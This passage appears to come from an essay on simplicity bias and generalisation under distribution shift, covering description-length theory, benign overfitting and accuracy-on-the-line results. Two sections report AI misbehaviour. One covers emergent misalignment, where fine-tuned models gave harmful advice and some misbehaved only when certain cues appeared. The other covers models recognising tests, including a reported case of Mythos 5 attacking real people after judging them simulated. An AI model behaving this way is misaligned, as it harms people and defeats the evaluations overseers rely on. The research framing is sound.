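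Reaching these scores also requires picking the best model, which Teney and colleagues did using results on the shifted test images. They stress that data from the training source can't replace this information. If the climber and the rock predict the label equally well, nothing in the training photographs shows which one the label refers to. The method therefore gives more models to choose from, but choosing the right one requires knowledge of the task that the training data doesn't provide.

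In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in methods that adjust a network after deployment. These methods change some of the network's weights to make its predictions on new, unlabelled inputs more confident. Five runs of one such method reached almost the same confidence on blurred photographs, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Shamsi and colleagues instead adjusted several copies of the network, kept them different from one another and combined their predictions. This raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points under various shifts, and penalising similar gradients made the results most consistent.

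### How the amount of data changes the preferred feature

Shah and colleagues' networks used the simplest feature even when it predicted less well, but networks don't always do so. Marty and colleagues offer a theory of when they switch. They treat training as a search for the cheapest way to encode the labels, where the cost of a model is

total cost = description length + N × excess loss

N is the number of training examples. The excess loss is how many more bits per label the model needs than the best possible predictor. The description length does not depend on N, while the second term grows with it.

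Suppose that a model based on a spurious feature takes 100 bits to describe and loses 0.30 bits per item, while a robust model takes 1,000 bits and loses 0.10. They cost the same when

100 + 0.30N = 1,000 + 0.10N

which gives N = 900/0.20 = 4,500. With fewer examples the spurious model is cheaper, and with more the robust one is. The line and the slightly bent parabola changed places at 100 readings for much the same reason.

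A third model loses only 0.02 bits per item but takes 5,000 bits to describe, because it has memorised many details of the places where the training data came from. These details are useful only in those places.

| Training examples | Spurious model | Robust model | Model with local details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **400** | 1,100 | 5,020 |
| 10,000 | 3,100 | **2,000** | 5,200 |
| 100,000 | 30,100 | 11,000 | **7,000** |

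A learner that minimises the total cost will choose the robust model when it has between 4,500 and 50,000 examples. With fewer examples, its simplicity bias does harm, and more data would help. Within the range, the bias keeps the learner from relying on the complicated local details. Above 50,000 examples, there is enough data that the third model, which learns even those details, has a lower total cost than the robust one.

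Marty and colleagues tested both cases with coloured digits. The network had to classify each handwritten digit as below 5 or not. In the first case, colour matched the label in about 75% of the training images, and shape matched it in all of them. Colour is easier to learn, but predicting from colour alone leaves a loss of 0.81 bits per image. Small networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on shape when trained on more.

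In the second case, Marty and colleagues made 15% of the labels disagree with the shape, so a network that used only the shape could be right at most 85% of the time. The images came from two environments in which the colours had opposite meanings, so colour alone was useless. But each environment had its own set of 50 patterns, one of which appeared in a strip of pixels at the edge of each image. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could tell which environment an image came from, interpret its colour correctly and predict every label. As the theory implies, the networks' reliance on shape first rose, then fell as they learned the patterns.

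Marty and colleagues repeated this with different amounts of noise and numbers of patterns. The predicted and observed crossing points correlated at 0.976. Noisier colours made the networks stop relying on colour sooner, and larger sets of patterns kept them relying on shape for longer.

The result is less surprising given how they measured description length. They trained a network on a few examples, recorded its loss on the next batch, then trained a new one on all the examples so far, and so on. If the loss on successive batches of 100 examples is 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 bits per example before it settles at 0.1, the excess is 80 + 30 + 10 = 120 bits, which is the model's description length. By this measure, a simple feature is one that the network learns from few examples, so we would expect networks trained on few examples to rely on simple features. The theory adds an estimate of how much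 data a network needs before it favors a better feature that takes more examples to learn.

The networks also switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch. Marty and colleagues tested only small networks on features that were easy to separate. In real photographs, features overlap, and each may only partly predict the label.

Even so, the formula helps explain the results on the bird photographs. A rule that uses the background and is right 95% of the time loses about 0.29 bits per label, or about 1,370 bits over the 4,795 training photographs. A rule that identifies every bird correctly has a lower total of description length and loss only if its description is less than 1,370 bits longer. In Roder and Schweighofer's version, which has no birds on mismatched backgrounds, the background rule loses nothing. More photographs of that kind would never give the rule that identifies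 birds the lower total, so more data helps only if it includes photographs where the background rule fails.

### When a perfect fit stays harmless

Marty and colleagues' formula concerns which feature a network uses. A network that fits its training data perfectly also fits any noise in the data, and a shift can change how much harm that does. Theorists have calculated this effect for linear models with more weights than examples. Training such a model starting from zero weights leads to the minimum-norm solution, which is the perfect fit with the smallest weights.

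In the favourable case, the inputs vary a lot along a few major directions, which contain most of the signal, and only slightly along many minor ones. The minimum-norm solution spreads the noise thinly over the minor directions. A new input has little in common with the training inputs along those directions, so the noise barely affects the prediction. Statisticians call this benign overfitting.

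Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, asked what happens when the inputs change but the relation of output to input may stay the same. Let n be the number of examples, k the number of major directions and R the effective number of minor ones. Suppose that a shift multiplies the variance of the inputs by α along the major directions and by β along the minor ones. For a noise variance of 1, the expected error from fitting noise is then, up to a constant factor,

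α × k/n + β × n/R

With no shift, α and β are both 1. The first term is the usual error from estimating k parameters, as in Akaike's theorem, and the second is the error from storing noise in the minor directions. The values below are for 100 examples and five major directions.

| Minor directions | Major variance | Minor variance | Error before shift | Error after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | doubled | divided by 10 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
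| 500 | halved | multiplied by 10 | 0.25 | 2.03 |
| 100,000 | doubled | divided by 10 | 0.051 | 0.100 |
| 100,000 | halved | multiplied by 10 | 0.051 | 0.035 |

The same shift can help one model and harm another. With 500 minor directions, most of the error comes from the stored noise, so the result depends mainly on the change along those directions. With 100,000, the noise is spread so thinly that even ten times the variance along them adds little error, and the result depends on the major directions. By this formula, having more minor directions makes a perfect fit safer when the shift is along them, but doesn't protect it against a shift along the major ones.

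The theorem behind the formula requires that the training inputs have the favourable structure and that the shift change only the variance along each direction, not the directions themselves. The formula leaves out the error from missing part of the signal, but that error was negligible in Mallinar and colleagues' experiments when the inputs had that structure.

In tests on CIFAR-10 photographs, blurring the test images, which reduces the variance along the minor directions, raised a linear classifier's accuracy. Adding random noise, which increases that variance, lowered its accuracy. Networks with several layers behaved the same way when each input contained more numbers than there were training examples. When there were more examples than numbers per input, as in ordinary image training, both kinds of shift made the networks worse, though shifts that increased the variance did more damage.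 The number of weights didn't affect this pattern. The theory therefore covers only the case where each input has more numbers than there are training examples, which is unusual for neural networks, even though nearly all of them have more weights than examples.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, drop the condition that the directions stay the same. They allow almost any change in the inputs, but assume that the relation between input and output is linear and does not change. Their main theorem covers ridge regression (linear regression with weight decay), including the case with no penalty, which gives the minimum-norm solution. If the signal lies mostly along the major directions, and the total variance along the minor ones grows by no more than a constant factor, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as it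 does without a shift. It doesn't matter how that variance is distributed among the minor directions.

A second theorem describes a case where this fails. The training inputs vary strongly along a few directions and weakly along the rest, but the new inputs vary equally along all of them. The error then shrinks no faster than 1/√n, however strong the weight decay. A hundred times as much data would reduce the error by a factor of ten at best, instead of the usual hundred.

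Tang and colleagues recommend principal component regression for such cases. It finds the major directions and fits a model to those alone, so it ignores any change along the minor ones. This brings the error back to 1/n in their example. In effect, it replaces a mild preference for small weights with a strict limit on the number of parameters, much as Forster and Sober would choose a smaller family. But it works only if the signal lies along the major directions. Leaving out a minor direction that affects the output will do little harm on the training source but a lot where the inputs vary along it, as with the bends that the line left out at x = 2.

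### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In one language model case, it is much harder to say what the simple solution is. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples, all of them insecure computer code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, a result researchers call emergent misalignment. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated the eradication of humanity.

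The training examples fit at least two rules: write insecure code when asked for code, or behave badly in general. Questions about other subjects lie outside the fine-tuning data, so only the model's biases can determine which rule it follows there, as with the digit and the vehicle. If the general rule is simpler, the misbehaviour could be another harmful effect of a simplicity bias.

Some evidence suggests that the general rule is at least fairly simple. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that the effect occurs in models with as few as half a billion parameters and, separately, that a single rank-1 adapter can be enough to produce it. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that engineers train while leaving the original ones fixed. A rank-1 adapter changes a weight matrix by the product of one column and one row of numbers, so for a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix it has 10,000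 adjustable numbers instead of the matrix's 25 million.

A small adapter doesn't always have the full effect. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026), rank-1 adapters trained on bad advice about sports or finance left about half of a 14-billion-parameter model's preference for harmless tasks in place, while rank-32 adapters removed far more. The more important gap in the evidence is that a small change might be enough for the narrow rule too. To show that simplicity explains the outcome, one has to compare how large a change the narrow rule and the broad rule each need.

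Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the general solution with the narrow one and found the general one much easier to reach on measures of efficiency and stability, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. If efficiency means getting a good fit from a small change in the weights, a preference for efficient solutions is close to the preference for small weights in linear models. Stability is different, because a solution could be stable without being simple.

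Zhang and colleagues looked for an alternative solution by training one model on risky financial advice with 29 different learning-rate schedules. No run combined an equal or lower training loss with clearly better behaviour on other subjects. In most of their experiments with various models and data, a lower training loss went with worse behaviour on other subjects, as one would expect if the general rule were the easiest way to fit the examples. But the 29 runs used the same model and data and may all have ended in the same region of the weights, so they are weak evidence that no good narrow solution exists.

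Another result from Zhang and colleagues suggests a different explanation. They fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Training on the answers with the most negative votes caused broad misbehaviour, and training on those with the most positive votes also did, to a lesser degree. Good answers can't teach a model a simple rule to behave badly, so the further training may instead have undone some of the earlier training that made the model safe, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

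Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the misbehaviour isn't really general. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the fine-tuning prompts in the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute from a prompt). After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. They calculated these correlations from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the layer that gave the best result, so distance probably predicts the harmfulness of a single answer less well.

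They also rewrote the fine-tuning data in a different form. The same content caused 52.5% less misbehaviour on average when written as computer code than as advice. The test questions are more like requests for advice than code, so this fits the result about distance.

Soligo and colleagues (2025) had found that fine-tuning models on different harmful data shifted their internal activations in nearly the same direction, as though the models had learned one general rule. Li and colleagues confirmed this for data of a similar form. In the Olmo model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, while the similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made its behaviour worse.

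This counts against the idea of a single switch from good to bad behaviour, but it doesn't rule out every kind of simplicity bias. A network that favours slowly varying functions would give similar answers to similar prompts, so changing its answers to one set of prompts would also change its answers to nearby prompts, with the effect fading with distance. On this view, simplicity means smoothness, so a narrow rule with a sharp boundary around the training subject would be more complex than the solution the network prefers. Nobody has yet tested this against the other explanations.

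The measurements are also less reliable than they first appeared. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse the misbehaviour almost at once, but that this apparent reversal was largely due to differences in answer length. When the answers were similar in length, models went back and forth between good and bad behaviour with repeated training.

Domingues and colleagues (November 2026) point out that most studies ask only a few dozen questions or fewer and have another language model judge the answers. Their own test has 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They applied it to eight models and 13 sets of fine-tuning data. For nearly every harmful set, they also trained models on good answers to the same prompts, and these models showed almost none of the effect. Forgetting is therefore probably not the whole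 explanation, though Zhang and colleagues' chemistry answers suggest that it may play some part.

Models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour could still misbehave in quite different ways, which makes it harder to explain them all by the simplicity of one general rule. Domingues and colleagues describe three competing kinds of account of the cause. In the first, fine-tuning strengthens a bad persona already present in the model. In the second, the model responds to the intentions the data imply. In the third, the effect comes from the training process. The simplicity explanation belongs mainly to the third kind. Each account has support from different models and data, so we can't tell from the existing results which is right.

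Marty and colleagues' formula suggests that training on good answers on other subjects would discourage a general rule, if there is one, because those answers would raise its loss and leave the narrow rule's loss unchanged. More examples of insecure code would not help, because both rules fit them. But Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues in which, after some remedies, the models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when the prompt contained certain cues. A rule to behave badly only when those cues are present also fits a mixture of good and bad examples, and it may be simpler than the narrow rule the engineers intended.

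## Does a higher held-out score predict a higher score on shifted data?

Held-out scores can greatly overestimate how well models will do on shifted data and still rank the best model first. Suppose three networks score 90%, 92% and 94% on held-out photographs, and 70%, 73% and 76% respectively in deployment. An engineer who relied on the held-out scores would overestimate accuracy in deployment but still choose the best network.

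Akaike's argument is also about choosing, since AIC ranks model families. Its proof assumes that old and new data come from the same distribution. But if rankings usually stay the same after a shift, a simpler family that scores higher on held-out data would usually score higher in deployment too. That conclusion would rest on an observed regularity rather than a theorem, so it matters how often the regularity holds.

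### ImageNet rebuilt

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 photographs from the larger collection used for the original, and two of them did the labelling that students had done the first time. For ImageNet, they gathered 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same years as the originals and, like the original team, paid online workers to check them. They then tested a decade's worth of existing models.

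Every model's accuracy fell, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The models' ranking hardly changed, as these ImageNet results show.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
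| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (not a deep network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Chance can't explain the drop, because the margin of error for 10,000 photographs is about one point. The results also count against the suspicion that researchers had tuned their models to the old test photographs over the years. If they had, the latest models, which had the most tuning behind them, should have gained less on the new photographs than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point on the original test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set.

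The remaining explanation is that the photographs themselves differ. Recht and colleagues could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate photographs. So a slight change in how people select photographs can lower a model's score by 11 points, even when they are trying to repeat the original procedure.

Whether the better models were more robust depends on the measure. They lost fewer percentage points of accuracy, but the best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the error rate of random features, an older method, less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%.

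### One line for many models

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern across more than 3,000 models and many kinds of shift. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its held-out accuracy, using a probit scale. This scale replaces each accuracy with the point on a bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale the points often fell very close to a straight line. R² measures how well the line fits, as the share of the variation in shifted scores that it accounts for.

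| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
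| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

The line fit poorly on Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images. The shifted images came from a hospital that was not in the training data and that stained and scanned tissue differently. Among models with 95% held-out accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The line also fit poorly when Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 photographs.

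### When to expect a line

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. Let the label y be +1 or −1, equally often. The input is a list of d numbers, equal to y times a fixed list μ, plus independent bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weights θ adds up the weighted inputs and answers with the sign of the total. Its accuracy on the probit scale is

z = θ·μ / (σ|θ|)

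where θ·μ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and |θ| is the length of θ. Now let a shift multiply μ by α and the noise by γ, and also push μ a distance β in a random direction Δ. The same classifier's accuracy becomes

z_new = (α/γ) × z + (β/(γσ)) × θ·Δ/|θ|

The last factor measures how closely the classifier's weights align with the random push. If the choice of classifier didn't depend on Δ, this factor is typically about 1/√d, or 0.003 for 100,000 inputs. Every classifier therefore falls almost exactly on a line with slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, a held-out accuracy of 90% becomes 82%, and 99% becomes 95%. The shift lowers every classifier's accuracy but changes the ranking only of those that were nearly tied.

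A spurious feature breaks the line because the shift then falls on an input that the classifiers do use, and use to different degrees. Suppose there are just two informative inputs, each equal to y plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, along with many irrelevant ones that contain only noise. In deployment, the second informative input loses its connection with the label. If a classifier gives the two informative inputs weights a and b, and its weights on the irrelevant inputs have a total length of c, then

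held-out z = (a + b)/√(a² + b² + c²)

shifted z = a/√(a² + b² + c²)

| Weight on the reliable input | Weight on the spurious input | Weight on irrelevant inputs | Held-out accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 79.3% | 65.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 87.6% | 71.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 92.1% | 76.0% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Across the first three rows, the classifiers rely progressively less on irrelevant inputs, and both scores rise. From the third row to the last, they rely less on the spurious input, and the held-out score falls while the shifted score rises. Under the same shift, a higher held-out score can therefore go with either a higher or a lower shifted score, depending on how the models being compared differ.

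Akaike's penalty discourages weights on irrelevant inputs, and in this example that benefit survives the shift. But the penalty would not exclude the spurious input, because with at least a moderate amount of data, that input improves the fit by far more than the penalty for one extra parameter.

Noise of equal strength in every direction can also weaken the linear relationship between held-out and shifted scores, even without a spurious feature, because it does the most damage to classifiers that rely on the directions in which photographs vary little. When Miller and colleagues added such noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, R² was only 0.44, compared with 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the photographs.

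### Networks that differ only in their random seed

A line fitted to models with accuracies between 35% and 83% gives little information about models that score almost the same. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied such models in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with equally good held-out scores.

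They trained 50 copies of ResNet50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. They also took a larger network that others had already trained on about 300 million images, and trained it further on ImageNet 30 times. The table gives average accuracies, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Test | ResNet50, 50 copies | Larger network, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
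| Held-out ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet50 copies' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. A copy's held-out score did not clearly predict how it would do on the damaged photographs. It predicted performance slightly better for objects in unusual settings, where the rank correlation was 0.22 for ResNet50 and 0.47 for the larger network.

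D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in medical models. They trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' results differed more on the new camera than on the standard test. Two copies gave equally trustworthy probabilities for the familiar cameras, but one was clearly more trustworthy than the other for the new camera.

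D'Amour and colleagues' genetic example uses linear models rather than neural networks. Some genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a linear model that predicts eye pressure can use one variant from each such cluster and ignore the rest. They built 1,000 models that used different variants from the clusters. All of them predicted about equally well for British people outside the training data, but their accuracy varied far more for people with other backgrounds, and the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.135. The models use the same number of variants and fit about equally well, so AIC gives no basis for choosing between them either.

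D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with cases where the best held-out score requires a spurious feature. One network, for example, learned to diagnose skin cancer partly from the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. A network that ignored the ink would have scored lower on held-out pictures, so the held-out score favours the wrong model in this case, whereas it doesn't favour any of the 50 copies over the others.

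### When the line slopes downwards

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies had overlooked downward slopes because their models were too alike. (ID stands for in-distribution, or held-out, and OOD for out-of-distribution, or shifted.)

They took ten trained networks and retrained only the last layer of each on the tumour images, using ten random seeds and between one and ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Among classifiers built on the same network, those with higher held-out accuracy tended to do worse at the new hospital. This pattern was hard to see because the differences in held-out accuracy were small, but it became obvious when they trained 24,000 more classifiers with the penalty on similar input gradients from *Evading the Simplicity Bias*. Accuracy at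 the new hospital often rose with held-out accuracy up to a point, then fell.

The pattern vanished when they kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and pooled all ten networks in one plot. The points then formed a vertical stripe, much like one in a large study from earlier that year that had found no trade-offs. Many researchers discard every model whose held-out score isn't close to the best, which would hide a trade-off in the same way.

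In four of five further data sets, higher held-out scores went with lower shifted scores to some extent. In one of these, the set of water birds and land birds, stopping training at the best held-out score would often miss the best shifted score. Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how common such cases are, and their clearest pattern comes from retrained last layers rather than whole networks.

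Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found a way to reverse the relationship, so that networks with higher held-out scores tended to have lower scores on shifted data. They used satellite images with 30 labels, in which the region of the world helped predict the label in the training data but not in the shifted test data. They trained more than 400 networks with various designs, learning rates and weight-decay settings.

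- With clean labels and a perfect fit to the training data, held-out and shifted accuracy rose together.
- When they corrupted labels with a probability of one half and the networks still fitted every one, higher held-out accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy.
- With the same corrupted labels but an imperfect fit, because of early stopping, stronger regularisation or narrower networks, the two rose together again, though less tightly than with clean labels.

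Coloured digits gave the same reversal once enough of the labels were wrong. In these experiments, a spurious clue alone did not reverse the line.

To fit a wrong label, a classifier has to use details that have nothing to do with the task. Sanyal and colleagues prove that this can cause a linear classifier to make errors under a shift, even one that leaves the relevant inputs unchanged. Suppose a classifier uses s irrelevant inputs, and the shift changes each of them slightly, on average against the classifier's answer. The combined effect grows in proportion to s, while the random variation around it grows only as √s. Going from 100 irrelevant inputs to 10,000 makes the effect a hundred times larger but the variation only ten times larger. With enough irrelevant inputs, the shift reverses nearly every answer.

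More data can make this worse. If 1% of labels are wrong, 1,000 examples contain 10 wrong labels and 100,000 contain 1,000, and the classifier needs more irrelevant inputs to fit them all. In a simulation with linear classifiers and noisy labels, larger training sets raised accuracy on held-out data but lowered it on shifted data. Forster and Sober warn about this kind of overfitting, but here the held-out score can fail to reflect most of the harm. Regularisation that stops a model from fitting wrong labels may therefore help more in deployment than a held-out test suggests.

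### The pattern in 2025 and 2026

The results on the rebuilt ImageNet and the linear trends reported in 2021 are now old, as are most of the networks tested. On many standard tests, researchers still find that networks with higher held-out scores tend to score higher on shifted data, but they no longer agree on what this trend means.

The positive correlation between held-out and shifted scores is familiar enough among language models that *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) controls for it. The paper tests whether success on one shifted test correlates with success on another, after subtracting the part that held-out performance explains, which would otherwise dominate the comparison.

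Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the line is a sign of a fault in the tests. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading test sets still show the line, so in their view those sets don't contain the harmful kind of shift they were built to measure. On this reading, the line is useful to an engineer only if their own deployment resembles the tests.

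An average over all the shifted data can also hide groups of examples on which models with higher held-out scores do worse. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds or thousands of models on each of several tasks, then searched the shifted data for such groups. They used some of the models to find the groups and others to check the result. The table gives the largest groups they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower between held-out and shifted scores.

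| Task | Models | Shifted examples | Share with a downward slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 1,800 | 71,433 | 77% |
| Toxic comments about other groups of people | 710 | 52,823 | 47% |
| Tumours, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 41% |
| Objects in another photograph collection | 4,200 | 2,656 | 30% |
| Tumours, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 27% |
| Wildlife at another camera | 2,980 | 6,122 | 25% |
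| Objects in sketches | 2,804 | 3,929 | 6% |

Across all the chest X-rays, the correlation between held-out and shifted accuracy was 0.86, but within the 77% it was −0.60. Both can be true if the models' accuracies differ much more on the other 23%. For example, if the model with higher held-out accuracy is 2 points less accurate than another on the 77% and 20 points more accurate on the rest, its overall shifted accuracy is still about 3 points higher. Patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs were more common in the 77%, so a hospital that chose the model with the best average accuracy could be choosing a worse one for them.

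Because the search looked for downward slopes, it is weak evidence of how often an engineer would find one by chance. Random samples of the same size kept the upward slope. But the checks on separate models make it unlikely that the groups are flukes. The search also didn't find much in the sketches, so it doesn't always produce a strong result.

Two papers from 2026 study shifts in where the data come from. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* changed the link between an example's source and its label, and found no strong correlation between held-out and shifted accuracy on the worst-off group, though with only five runs per model. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* examined a widely used collection of real and fake news, in which articles carry traces of their source. It tested DistilBERT, a small language model, on topics absent from training. The model's F1 score, which falls with false alarms and missed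 cases, averaged 0.9999 on validation data and 0.26 on the new topics. All five seeds had nearly the same validation score, so that score couldn't have helped pick the best one. Part of the drop came from a badly placed cut-off between real and fake. The best cut-off, chosen with hindsight, would have raised the score to 0.80.

### Do simpler or larger models sit above the line?

A model above the line does better on shifted data than its held-out score predicts. If simple models were usually above the line, simplicity would be a reason to expect robustness, apart from its effect on held-out accuracy.

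Miller and colleagues found no such advantage on the shifts where the line fitted well. Changing a model's size, regularisation, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. Old methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests lay on the same line as deep networks. On these shifts, then, a simplicity bias gave no benefit beyond what its effect on the held-out score predicted.

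Pretraining on other data sometimes moved models off the line. On the wildlife camera images, networks first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's greater variety of viewpoints helped the networks handle new cameras. On satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead, the same pretraining improved both scores but kept the networks on the same line as those trained from scratch.

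Simplicity matters in some of the cases where the linear trend fails. In the Gaussian model with unequal variation, a penalty on large weights protects a classifier against added noise. On the fake news data, a simple linear model ranked the articles on new topics better than DistilBERT did, with an average precision of 0.95 against 0.86. DistilBERT had learned the traces of each source more sharply, so its score fell further when they stopped being informative. But a linear model would have had no such advantage if the traces had been simpler to learn than the content, as the digits were simpler than the vehicles in the images that Shah's group made by joining the two.

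### Models that recognise tests

A network given photographs can't interpret differences between the test set and the deployment data as signs of a test, but a language model can notice that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic checked for this in its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators examined the model's internal workings during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge connected internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models.

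This weakens the inference from good behaviour in tests to good behaviour in use. If every test looks like a test, the rules "behave well always" and "behave well whenever this might be a test" give the same results, however many tests there are. Signs of testing are then like the background in the bird photographs, because they accompany good behaviour throughout the evaluation and may be missing afterwards.

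If a model does nothing wrong in 1,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its rate of bad behaviour in such situations is below 0.3%. If it suspected a test in 900 of them and we count only the other 100, that limit rises to 3.0%. Even those 100 are a fair sample of ordinary use only if they don't differ from it in some other way.

The 43% figure doesn't show that the model behaves worse when it expects no test. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size of the effect on behaviour, or even of its direction. The figure also doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real use, because it might suspect a test just as often with ordinary users. Finding out whether the suspicion matters would require changing how test-like a situation seems, keeping the task the same, and comparing the behaviour.

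Monitoring models while they work could make up for some of what tests miss. But monitoring is also getting harder, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute's pre-deployment tests indicate that several properties that monitoring relies on are weakening.

Bad behaviour in a test can be informative even if the model believed that nothing was real. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at AISI, the earlier model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would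 harm real people. A model that wrongly concludes that it is in a simulation can make the same mistake outside a test, so Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasoned that it was in a simulation.

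## What evidence could justify a simplicity bias beyond the training distribution?

When a held-out score can't show how an X-ray network will do at a new hospital, a company can test the network at several hospitals that supplied no training data and average the accuracies. If the hospitals were chosen at random from a pool, the result is a fair estimate of the network's average accuracy across all hospitals in the pool, just as a test set gives a fair estimate for further photographs. But the sample size is now the number of environments (settings with their own data distributions, such as hospitals or camera locations).

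That makes the sample very small. The table applies Hoeffding's inequality to environments, at 95% confidence, and assumes the company measures accuracy at each hospital exactly.

| Environments tested | Margin for the average accuracy | Chance that the next one is worse than all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 points | 17% |
| 20 | 30 points | 5% |
| 100 | 14 points | 1% |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 0.1% |

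A million X-rays from each of five hospitals would not narrow the 61 points. The last column may matter more to a hospital about to buy the network. It follows from symmetry, because if the next hospital comes from the same pool, each of the six is equally likely to be the worst.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case. If the five accuracies are 86%, 88%, 90%, 90% and 91%, the usual calculation, which assumes that accuracies follow a bell curve, gives an average of 89% with a margin of only 2.5 points. But if a fifth of all hospitals use a scanner that makes the network fail, there is a 33% chance that none of the five uses it, and then the company could not detect the problem from the five scores.

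### Akaike's trade-off with environments

Akaike's reasoning about samples of data points also applies to samples of whole environments, such as hospitals. Suppose an input x has a variance of 1, and its effect on the output varies between hospitals with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose also that each hospital provides so much data that noise within hospitals hardly matters.

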